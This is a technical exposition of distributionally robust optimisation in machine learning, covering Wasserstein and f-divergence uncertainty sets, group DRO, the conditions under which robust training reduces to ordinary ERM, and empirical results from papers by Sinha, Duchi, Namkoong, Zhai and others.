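A loss is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if moving an example by a distance $d$ never changes its loss by more than $Kd$. In the noise example, $K = 0.5$. For any $Q$ in the ball, the best transport plan pairs each shifted example $z'$ with the original $z$ it came from, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta;z') - \ell(\theta;z)\big] \le K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|z'-z\|\big] \le rK.$$

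The worst-case loss is therefore at most the training loss plus $rK$, a bound that *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) states. Since $K$ usually depends on $\theta$, minimising the bound means fitting the data while keeping the loss from rising steeply around them. The radius $r$ acts like the strength of a regularisation penalty on that steepness.

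*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that the bound is exact if examples can move without limit and the loss is the maximum of several linear functions, because the adversary can then follow the steepest function as far as its budget allows. If the recogniser's loss levelled off at 1, the true worst case at $r = 2$ would be 1.0, but the bound would still be 1.5. For a general loss, Kuhn and colleagues warn that even computing $K$ is hard. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) also gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss by letting the adversary move each training example to only one new position instead of splitting its probability among several.

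Linear models are the best-understood exact case. Suppose that the prediction depends on $\theta^\top x$, that only the inputs move, and that the loss is the absolute error or one of the usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines. The worst case is then exactly the training loss plus $r$ times a norm of $\theta$. Which norm depends on how one measures distance between inputs. For $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $r = 0.1$:

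| Distance between two inputs | Norm of $\theta$ | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Euclidean: 5 | 0.5 |
| Largest change in any feature | Sum of absolute values: 7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes | Largest absolute value: 4 | 0.4 |

The squared error needs a different cost, because it gets steeper as the error grows. With an unbounded input space, an adversary could move a millionth of the probability an enormous distance and raise the expected loss without limit. Charging for squared distance prevents this. If the average squared distance may not exceed $r^2$, the worst case is

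$$\left(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}} + r\,\|\theta\|\right)^2,$$

which Blanchet and colleagues identify with an existing method, the square-root LASSO, when the norm is the sum of absolute values. A mean squared error of 4 and a norm of 5 give $(2 + 0.5)^2 = 6.25$ at $r = 0.1$.

Sometimes the penalty has no effect on the decision. For Scarf's newsvendor, how steeply the loss changes with demand depends on the costs of unsold newspapers and unmet demand, not on the size of the order. The 2015 paper points out that the newsvendor should therefore order the same number of newspapers at every radius.

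For smooth losses in general, a small budget on squared distance adds approximately $r$ times the root-mean-square length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. A small chi-square ball instead adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. If five recordings all had a loss of 0.6, no reweighting could change the average, but a little noise might still raise all five losses sharply. (Most of the existing statistical guarantees require a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out, and so they are about overfitting more than about shift.)

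### Perturbing each input at a price

For a neural network, the worst case over a fixed Wasserstein ball is generally intractable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a price, much as a KL penalty replaces a KL ball. The adversary pays $\lambda$ for each unit of transport cost $c$, and its problem splits into a separate one for each training example $z_0$:

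$$\phi_\lambda(\theta; z_0) = \max_z\big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \lambda\,c(z, z_0)\big\}.$$

In the main experiments, $c$ is the squared Euclidean distance between inputs, with an infinite cost for changing the label. Each training step draws an example, adjusts its input with 15 steps of gradient ascent on the expression in braces, and then updates $\theta$ using the loss on the altered input. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. With $\lambda = 0.5$ in the noise example, every recording becomes half a level noisier, which raises its loss by 0.25 and incurs a penalty of 0.125.

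The penalty for moving an input has to be large enough for gradient ascent to find the maximum. If the loss is $x^2$ and the penalty is $2(x-x_0)^2$, an input at 1 moves to 2. If the penalty is only $0.5(x-x_0)^2$, the loss minus the penalty grows without limit as the input moves farther, so there is no maximum. In general, there is a single peak if the penalty curves upwards more sharply than the loss. This isn't guaranteed for networks made of ReLU units, whose output has kinks, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard. They recommend smooth units instead.

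The method is close to adversarial training, which defends models against adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that cause mistakes and are often too small for people to notice. Adversarial training searches for the worst change of size at most $\epsilon$ to each training input and trains on the result. The simplest version takes one step along the gradient, and stronger ones take several. Every example has the same limit, whereas a Wasserstein adversary has one budget for the whole dataset, so it can leave some examples unchanged and make larger changes where they do the most damage. At $r = \epsilon$ it can make any change that adversarial training allows, so its worst-case loss is at least as high.

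### The certificate and what followed

The penalty also yields a bound for a fixed radius. By the definition of $\phi_\lambda$, no move can raise an example's loss above $\phi_\lambda$ plus the charge for the move. Averaging over any shift with a mean squared distance of at most $r^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \lambda r^2 + \frac1n\sum_i \phi_\lambda(\theta; z_i).$$

This bound is the "certificate" in the title. In the noise example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound at $r = 0.5$ is 0.75, which equals the worst case. At $r = 1$ it is 1.125, while the true worst case is 1.0. The bound is tightest at the distance that the perturbed examples moved.

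This bound falls short of a guarantee for a deployed network in two ways. First, it needs an extra term for sampling error to cover new draws from $P$. Sinha and colleagues leave this term out of their plots and admit it may be too large for security-critical uses. Second, the bound requires the true maximum for every example. In their test on handwritten digits, the expression being maximised had the required shape for 98% of the training images.

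On those digits, every method reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. Under small attacks, the new method made fewer errors than ERM and three kinds of adversarial training. When the penalty for moving the data was halved, the penalised loss was no longer concave around more than 10% of the images, and the methods' results were closer together. Under large attacks, the new method did worse than networks trained specifically against attacks that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount.

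A test closer to ordinary distribution shift used a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. During training the adversary nudged the state that followed each move. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and counted how many steps, out of 400, the pole stayed up:

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
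| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both controllers scored 400 in three easier environments. The gains are large, but the test suits the method, because different physics changes where the pole goes next, which is what the adversary had been changing. The comparison also included no other robust method.

*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) later extended the certificates to classifiers that average their predictions over random noise. Blanchet and colleagues describe sets of distributions based on the Sinkhorn divergence, a variant of optimal transport, and a 2023 framework in which the adversary both moves examples and reweights them. This framework would suit a hospital whose scanner and mix of patients both differ from those in the training data.

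### What counts as a small move

The transport cost determines which shifts the training simulates. Two changes to a digit image of 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, show how much depends on it:

| Change | Largest change in a pixel | Euclidean distance | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 |
| Eight pixels from black to white | 1 | 2.8 | 8 |

The first change leaves the digit readable, but the second might join two strokes and turn one digit into another. The two changes are the same size in Euclidean distance, and the other two distances rank them in opposite orders. Setting the cost of a change to infinity rules it out. Sinha and colleagues do this to keep labels fixed, and suggest doing it to confine changes to a small region of an image.

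Pixel distance is a poor measure of how images differ between hospitals. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, a Euclidean ball large enough to include that shift also lets the adversary change a few critical pixels in each image, so training prepares for many changes that no scanner would make. Counting changed letters has the same problem with dialect. Replacing "lift" with "elevator" changes most of the letters but keeps the meaning, while replacing "now" with "not" changes the meaning with a single letter.

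One remedy is to measure distance between learned features, such as the numbers in a late layer of a trained network, in the hope that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. Duchi and colleagues similarly compare word pairs using GloVe vectors, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. But features learned from old data may not capture what distinguishes the new hospital, and a point in feature space need not correspond to any real image. The radius also loses its physical units, which makes it harder to choose.

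### Shifts in the inputs alone

Keeping the labels fixed prevents the adversary from introducing label errors, but only as long as the changes to the inputs are small. When Sinha and colleagues perturbed images of digits until their network misclassified them, the results often looked like the digit the network predicted, so the original label was arguably wrong.

Duchi and colleagues' remedy for gerrymandering, latent covariate mixtures, avoids this problem by reweighting the inputs without moving them. In their toy regression, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have labels with noise of standard deviation 1. The other 15% lie to the left and have no noise. A line of slope 1 through the origin has an average absolute error of 0.80 on the large group, which is the lowest the noise allows, and 1.0 on the small group.

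Suppose an adversary can choose any 15% of the population. If it can choose by input and label together, about three quarters of the points it chooses come from the large group and happen to have large label noise, and the worst-case error is about 1.89. If it can choose only by input, it concentrates on the small group, and the worst-case error is about 1.16.

Duchi and colleagues estimate the average error at each input by letting low losses at nearby examples offset a high loss at one example, with a penalty that grows with distance. This largely cancels the effect of an isolated bad label, but the estimated error stays high in a region where every example is hard. A smoothness parameter limits how fast the worst-case weights change between inputs. Setting it to zero gives ERM, and letting it go to infinity gives DRO over inputs and labels together. The choice of distance matters here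 too, and the theoretical guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows.

They tested the method on criminal records, predicting who would reoffend, with a cap of 2.5. For each of seven attributes, they took the higher of two errors, one on people with the attribute and one on people without it. ERM's error was between 37.5% and 44.6%. CVaR over inputs and labels raised it by 1.2 to 7.4 points, and a chi-square version raised it by 4.0 to 10.9. With the better of two smoothness settings, shifting only the inputs lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points for six attributes and raised it by 0.4 for the seventh. This improvement over ERM is small, but the more pessimistic sets clearly did harm. The method also had lower losses than ERM and CVaR over inputs and labels when trained on red wines and tested on white ones, a shift its guarantee doesn't cover.

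Even a shift in all the inputs may be broader than necessary. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user choose which variables may change and which must keep their distribution. In their example, a diagnostic model moves to a hospital where doctors order a certain blood test less often for similar patients. The worst case had a very different age distribution when all the inputs could shift, but the ages stayed the same when only test orders could shift, given each patient's characteristics. The method evaluates a finished model rather than training one. Because it selects from existing records, it cannot use emergency-department data to test how a model handles events that occur only in intensive care.

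## When robust training returns the ordinary model

Raising the cap or radius never lowers a given model's worst-case loss. Training, however, depends on how models compare, so if the same model is best at every radius, DRO returns the ERM model.

### One model with the lowest losses throughout

Suppose one recogniser has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 on five recordings, and another has losses of 2.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first does much worse on the last recording. But sorted from lowest to highest, the second's losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.1, each at least as high as the first's loss in the same position. The worst-case loss under a weight cap or over an f-divergence ball depends only on the sorted losses, so the first recogniser does at least as well whatever the size of the cap or ball.

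A random loss $V$ stochastically dominates another, $U$, if $V$ is at least as likely as $U$ to exceed any threshold. Duchi and Namkoong point out that if the loss of every other parameter setting dominates that of $\theta_\star$, then $\theta_\star$ is optimal for every f-divergence ball. This includes the ball of radius zero, so $\theta_\star$ is also the ERM solution.

This is a strong condition, but linear regression can meet it. Suppose that $y = \theta_\star^\top x + \varepsilon$ and, at each $x$, the noise $\varepsilon$ is symmetric around zero with a single peak. Any other $\theta$ moves the centre of the errors away from zero, which makes large errors more common. With standard normal noise, the error exceeds 2 in either direction 4.6% of the time under $\theta_\star$, and 16.0% of the time under a prediction that is off by 1. If the noise is much larger for some inputs than for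 others, those inputs have the highest losses and get the most weight, but the best line stays the same.

In Duchi and Namkoong's other example, $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The error $\theta^\top x - y$ is then also Gaussian with mean zero, whatever $\theta$ is, so models differ only in the variance of their errors. Least squares minimises that variance and therefore the chance that the size of the error exceeds any given threshold.

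Both results apply to the full distribution $P$. On a finite sample, the robust estimate generally differs from the least-squares estimate, and Duchi and Namkoong note that it may be less efficient, meaning that it needs more data for the same precision. In these cases, robust training has no benefit to offset any loss of efficiency.

The equivalence fails when the noise is asymmetric or the data mix groups that follow different rules. Suppose 90% of the data follow a line of slope 1 and 10% a line of slope −1, with the same spread of inputs and the same noise. Least squares gives a slope of 0.8. As CVaR concentrates on an ever smaller fraction of the data, its slope approaches 0, which fits the two groups equally well. Duchi and Namkoong prove that CVaR behaves this way in regression, as it does in the earlier task of choosing a single point for several groups.

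### When the loss counts mistakes

Classifiers are usually judged by their error rate, which is the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that for this loss the robust and ordinary problems rank models in the same order.

Let $p$ be a model's error rate. The adversary can give all the misclassified examples one weight, $r_1$, and all the others another, $r_0$. Averaging the weights within each set leaves the weighted error unchanged, and it cannot increase the divergence because $f$ is convex. The weights average 1, so the problem becomes

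$$\max_{r_0,\,r_1 \ge 0} \; p\,r_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0 = 1, \qquad p f(r_1) + (1-p) f(r_0) \le \rho.$$

The worst-case error rate depends on the model only through its ordinary error rate $p$. It rises with $p$, because less reweighting is needed to raise the share of errors from 20% to 40% than from 10% to 40%. For a weight cap $w$, the worst-case error rate is $\min(1, wp)$, as *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) also shows. For a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$, it is $\min\big(1,\, p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\big)$.

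| Error rate $p$ | Worst case, cap $w = 4$ | Worst case, chi-square $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the cap or radius changes the numbers in a column but never their order. Models whose worst case reaches 1 tie, and if even the best model reaches 1, the robust problem gives no basis for choosing between them. Hu and colleagues conclude that anyone who picks the regularisation strength by worst-case error over such a ball will pick the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

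A randomised classifier can have a lower worst-case error than a deterministic one. Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of the examples wrong, with no mistakes in common. With example weights capped at 10, each has a worst-case error of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them for each prediction gives an expected loss of 0.5 on 20% of the examples, so the worst-case error falls to 0.5 while the average stays at 10%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* proves that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error. The benefit requires that the shift not depend on how the coin lands.

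### Smooth training losses

The error rate is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that DRO still has a solution that predicts the most common label for each input, given unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and one of the usual surrogates.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some input 70% of the labels are A and 30% are B, and the robust classifier predicts B. For B to be the best prediction on the weighted data, each example labelled B must have more than 7/3 times the weight of each example labelled A. But a classifier that predicts B has a higher loss on A, so the adversary could increase the loss by moving weight back to A. This would also reduce the divergence, so the original weights were not the worst case.

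With limited data and a limited model, the two methods can give different classifiers. For models that output a single number, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of DRO (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. One example is the KL penalty applied to the logistic loss $\ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence in that answer. At temperature 1, the tilted loss is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell} = 1 + e^{-m}$, so minimising it gives the same model as ERM with the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, a standard choice for classification.

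Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. Their argument is specific to classification, where training and testing use different losses. They accept that DRO can produce a more robust regression model, as measured by the loss, when training and testing use the same one. Even in classification, each method did best on its own objective when they measured the surrogate loss instead of the error rate.

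### Why groups break the equivalence

The result for the error rate requires an adversary that can weight each example separately. Suppose that a common accent makes up 90% of the data and a rarer one 10%, and compare two recognisers:

| | Error, common accent | Error, rarer accent | Average error | Worst case, cap of 3 on examples | Worst case, cap of 3 on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.058 | 0.174 | 0.134 |
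| Recogniser B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.192 | 0.072 |

Model A has the lower average error, so it stays ahead when we weight individual examples. Weighting whole groups instead puts model B ahead, because its error on the rarer accent is much lower.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5. In the tests below, the structured version treats each class as a group. The figures are percentage error rates averaged over 50 random splits. The worst case is taken over shifts in the class proportions.

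| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, DRO on examples | Average, DRO on classes | Worst case, ERM | Worst case, DRO on examples | Worst case, DRO on classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letters | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satellite images | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

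On the census data, unstructured DRO is almost indistinguishable from ERM. Adding structure does not always help. On the satellite images, DRO on classes raised the average error by 7 points without improving the worst case.

### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO made little difference on two of their datasets until they used strong regularisation or early stopping. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. It covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training losses and takes a gradient step, which they call generalised reweighting. This includes importance weighting with fixed weights, CVaR, f-divergence balls and group DRO, but not Wasserstein training, which alters the examples themselves.

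A linear model with three parameters is trained on two examples, $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ with target 1 and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ with target 2. Many parameter settings fit both, including $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$. With the squared loss, every gradient step adds multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the parameters. If training starts from zero, the second and third parameters stay equal, so the only setting that can fit both examples is $(1,1,1)$. Giving the second example more weight makes training fit it sooner but doesn't change the final parameters.

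Zhai and colleagues prove this for any linear model with linearly independent training inputs, provided that the training loss goes to zero. They show that it goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR's weights might never settle, because examples keep crossing the threshold. But the average loss is never larger than the worst-case loss, so the conclusion still holds if CVaR training brings its own objective to zero.

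In a test on six images of digits, five zeros and a one, a linear model with 784 parameters converged to the same parameters whether it was trained with ERM, importance weighting or group DRO.

For neural networks the result is approximate. A very wide network's parameters change very little during training, so it behaves almost like a linear model. Zhai and colleagues show that at any test input of bounded size, the gap between the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks shrinks towards zero as the width grows. The proof assumes the squared loss, a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU), a final layer whose weights start at zero, and training that continues indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge criticism that networks in this regime may not represent typical neural networks.

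Classification with the logistic loss needs a different argument, since this loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. For a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so increasing an example's margin by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ cancels a tenfold weight. This increase is large relative to a margin of 3 but small relative to a margin of 100. In the limit, a linear classifier separates the classes with the largest possible margin whatever the example weights, as long as none of them tends to zero.

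### Regularisation, early stopping and other ways out

Regularisation makes the end point depend on the weights. But Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularised network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$. The penalty therefore has little effect unless it noticeably worsens the fit. On the six images, the three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 but different ones with a penalty of 10. This matches what Sagawa and colleagues found with strong penalties.

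Early stopping avoids the assumption of endless training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that training starts to move towards the maximum-margin classifier very late, and converges to it exponentially slowly even in linear models. A network stopped before then can still reflect the loss weights. However, Zhai and colleagues report that reweighting did not significantly beat ERM in benchmarks of real applications, even with early stopping. There are exceptions, such as the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, where group DRO led by more than eight points on MultiNLI.

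Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall like a power of the margin $m$, such as $1/m$ for large $m$. Cancelling a tenfold weight then means multiplying the margin by ten, rather than adding 2.3 as with cross-entropy, so the weights continue to matter however long training lasts. The loss can also be designed to favour larger margins for small groups. Zhai and colleagues note that this requires multiplying the model's scores by a different factor for each group, because adding a constant affects only the path of training.

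The problem is also smaller when the trainable part of the model cannot fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) write in *Thumb on the Scale* that this is often the case when only the last layer is retrained. They find that weighting still works there, but the best weights depend on the ratio of parameters to examples.

### Robust training as a way to choose the data mix

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, ordinary training with the right fixed group weights gives the group DRO solution. In the earlier example, with 90% of the data around 0 and 10% around 10, weighting the two groups equally gives the robust answer of 5.

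Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove a general version. Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the worst group risk, with finitely many groups whose risks $R_g$ are differentiable at $\theta^*$. Then there are shares $q_g \ge 0$ adding up to 1 such that

$$\sum_g q_g \nabla R_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If no such shares existed, moving from $\theta^*$ in some direction would lower every group's risk at once, and therefore the worst risk, so $\theta^*$ could not be a minimum. The result extends to infinitely many distributions if smoothness conditions hold and nearly all of each distribution's probability lies in the same bounded region.

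If the loss is not convex, a zero gradient does not guarantee that $\theta^*$ minimises the average loss on the reweighted data. In Słowik and Bottou's counterexample, the two risks are $\tanh(1+\theta)$ and $\tanh(1-\theta)$, plus a tiny term that keeps $\theta$ finite. The larger risk is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where both are 0.76. The equal mixture of the two risks has zero gradient at this point, but the point is a local maximum of the mixture. At $\theta = 2$, the mixture has fallen to about 0.12, while the first risk has risen to 0.995. Ordinary training on the equal mixture would therefore move away from the robust solution. Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in large networks, and say the usual algorithms for group DRO would not find these solutions either. Their expectation that such cases are rare rests on observations of how large networks train, not on a proof.

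They also prove a converse, for a version of DRO that subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's risk:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \{R_g(\theta) - r_g\}.$$

A model that locally minimises the average loss on any mix of groups also locally minimises the robust objective if each $r_g$ is set to the model's risk on group $g$. The ERM model is therefore a robust solution for someone who finds its existing differences in risk between groups acceptable.

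Someone who knows the right mix of groups can collect or weight the data to match it and train normally, which weakens the contrast between robust training and data curation. Group DRO searches for the mix during training, but the mix it finds depends on the model, the loss, the choice of groups and the constants $r_g$, so it does not give a universally fair dataset. Plain group DRO sets all the constants equal, which can be a poor choice. For example, if a bad microphone keeps one group's error at 0.30 or above, lowering the other groups' errors below 0.30 does not improve the plain DRO objective.

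Słowik and Bottou suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest risk the model can reach when trained for that group alone. DRO then limits how much each group loses by sharing a model. With enough data to estimate these risks well, no shared model can achieve lower ones. Słowik, Bottou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation*, therefore see no point in using DRO if these risks are already unacceptable, and the remedy is better data or a better model for the group concerned.

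Even when DRO helps, its effect on overall accuracy depends on how common each group is. In Słowik and Bottou's illustration with a linear classifier, ERM correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while DRO correctly classifies 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population, DRO lowers overall accuracy.

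## What robust training gains and costs in practice

When robust training changes the model, it usually lowers the loss on rare or difficult cases and raises it a little on the rest. Duchi and Namkoong measured both effects in simulations and on real data.

### When the rule itself changes

In their first simulation, Duchi and Namkoong used 100 training examples with five features each. A fixed direction in feature space determined the labels, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other, but a random 10% of examples got the wrong label. They trained one linear classifier with ERM and three with Cressie–Read balls of radius $\rho = 0.5$ and exponents $k$ of 4, 2 and 1.5, of which 1.5 allows the largest shifts. They then rotated the direction by up to 180 degrees and tested each classifier on 100,000 new examples per angle.

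ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation. As the angle grew, the order reversed, and the classifier with $k = 1.5$ did best at large angles.

No guarantee covers the largest rotations. To imitate a full reversal of the rule, an adversary would have to give the mislabelled tenth of the data a weight of 9 and the rest a weight of 1/9. That change has a chi-square divergence of about 3.6, far above the radius of 0.5. The robust classifiers still did better on these rotations, but part of the gain may come from their smaller scores. The simulation uses the hinge loss, which grows with the size of a wrong score, so a score of 2 on the wrong side gives a loss of 3, while a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.5. After a reversal, a classifier trained on the old rule is wrong about most examples, so one with smaller scores has a lower loss without being right any more often.

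In a second simulation, one feature mattered more in the 5% of cases where it was largest. With 2,000 training examples, raising the radius lowered the 90th percentile of the loss but slightly raised the average.

### Typed digits among handwritten ones

For a test on real images, Duchi and Namkoong started from 60,000 handwritten digits and replaced up to 600 images of each digit with typed ones in various fonts. The training procedure did not know which images were typed. They took the features from a small network trained in the ordinary way, so robust training affected only the final linear layer. These are the error rates on typed digits, in per cent, for ERM and for a chi-square ball with $\rho = 50$:

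| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, robust | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 1.67% | 5.07 | 3.82 | 9.35 | 4.13 | 6.59 | 5.91 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

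When 10% of the training digits are typed, robust training cuts the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. It raises the error on handwritten digits by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but that error stays below 1% at every radius.

When the training data contains no typed digits, the overall gain is about half a point, and performance on digit 6 gets worse. The adversary can therefore only give more weight to difficult handwriting, which seems to resemble type for only some digits.

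A radius of 50 is just large enough for a group with a 1% share to become the whole population. It is far larger than a 10% group needs and far too small for a 0.1% group, yet the proportional gain is greatest at 10%. The number of typed examples probably matters more than how well the radius fits the group's share, since the robust model can learn from 6,000 typed images at 10% and only 60 at 0.1%. Adding even those 60 images lowers ERM's error by 5.2 points, three times the largest overall gain from robust training in the table.

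Robust training improves overall accuracy only if typed digits are common enough in use. If the robust model loses 0.15 points on handwriting, then after training with 1% typed digits it beats ERM once typed digits make up more than about 15% of the images. After training with 10%, the break-even point is about 9%, so robust training sacrifices almost no overall accuracy even if the mix never changes.

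Two further tests gave less uniform results. In predicting violent crime rates for 2,118 communities, a larger radius slowly raised the median error but lowered the largest error, which was much smaller than with the usual penalties on parameter size. In recognising 120 breeds of dog, where an answer counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five guesses, accuracy rose from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% on average. The trade-off does not predict the rise in average accuracy, which Duchi and Namkoong attribute to the regularising effect of a small radius. Extra weight on hard examples may also have helped by correcting an imbalance in the data, because they built the classifier from 120 separate yes-or-no models, each with 100 positive images and 11,900 negative ones.

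### Fewer examples behind each estimate

A worst-case average draws on only part of the data. With a weight cap of 50, it is the average over the hardest 2% of examples, or 200 out of 10,000. For other uncertainty sets, a standard rule of thumb from survey sampling estimates the effective sample size as $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. In a chi-square ball that mean is at most $1 + 2\rho$, so at $\rho = 50$ the 60,000 digit images can carry as little information as about 600 equally weighted ones.

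Enlarging the set by lowering the exponent $k$ below 2 costs more, because it slows the rate at which additional data help. Duchi and Namkoong's rates for $k = 2$ and $k = 1.5$ are two cases of a general formula, which holds for bounded losses and describes how fast the gap to the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks:

$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,k_*)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The gap shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for every $k \ge 2$. At $k = 1.25$ it shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many examples.

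The reason is rare events. Suppose that a model's loss is 0 except in an event of probability $p$, when it is 1. The ball limits the average of $L^k$, and the event contributes $pL^k$ to that average, so its weight $L$ can be at most of the order $p^{-1/k}$. The adversary can therefore raise its probability from $p$ to something of the order $p \cdot p^{-1/k} = p^{1/k_*}$. For $p = 1/1000$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the worst-case losses are:

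| Objective | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.001 |
| $k = 4$ | 0.009 |
| $k = 2$ | 0.033 |
| $k = 1.5$ | 0.060 |

A sample of 1,000 examples misses the event about 37% of the time. The training loss is then 0 under every objective, and the last column gives the resulting error. Substituting $p = 1/n$ into $p^{1/k_*}$ gives the slow rate, $n^{-1/k_*}$. When $k$ is above 2, this error is smaller than ordinary sampling noise, so the noise determines the rate instead.

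No training method can avoid the slow rate on every distribution, because no method can learn about events missing from the sample. The rate can be faster on a particular distribution. Duchi and Namkoong show that the fitted parameters eventually converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate if the worst-case loss is smooth enough in the parameters. Their finite-sample proof relies on covering all the candidate models with finitely many representatives. Zhou and Liu, in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, derive bounds for cases where this covering argument fails.

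### Hard examples that are simply wrong

An example can have a high loss because it is mislabelled, and robust training then gives extra weight to the mistake. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, blame this for much of the method's poor record on real data. They trained a small network on 5,049 criminal records from the COMPAS dataset to predict who will reoffend. Under CVaR and the chi-square ball, test accuracy was lower than under ERM and jumped up and down between passes through the data. The robust losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

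To test their explanation, they trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. Robust training was stable and accurate on the remaining records. This alone does not prove that the removed records were errors, because the procedure discards a fifth of the data for being badly fit by ERM, and some people are hard to predict. Better evidence comes from their next test, in which they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM got slightly worse, while both robust methods lost a lot of accuracy and became unstable again.

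Their remedy, called DORO (for "distributional and outlier robust optimisation"), is to discard the very worst examples before looking for the worst case. In each batch of $m$ examples it works as follows:

1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Drop the $\epsilon m$ examples with the highest losses, rounded down.
3. Find the worst-case weights for the rest and update the model.

In terms of distributions, the objective is

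$$\min_\theta\;\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U(P')}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)],$$

where $P'$ is any distribution that remains after removing a share $\epsilon$ of the training distribution. The inner minimum is the optimistic correction of robust statistics, and the maximum is ordinary DRO. Because of the rounding, $\epsilon = 0.01$ does nothing in batches of fewer than 100.

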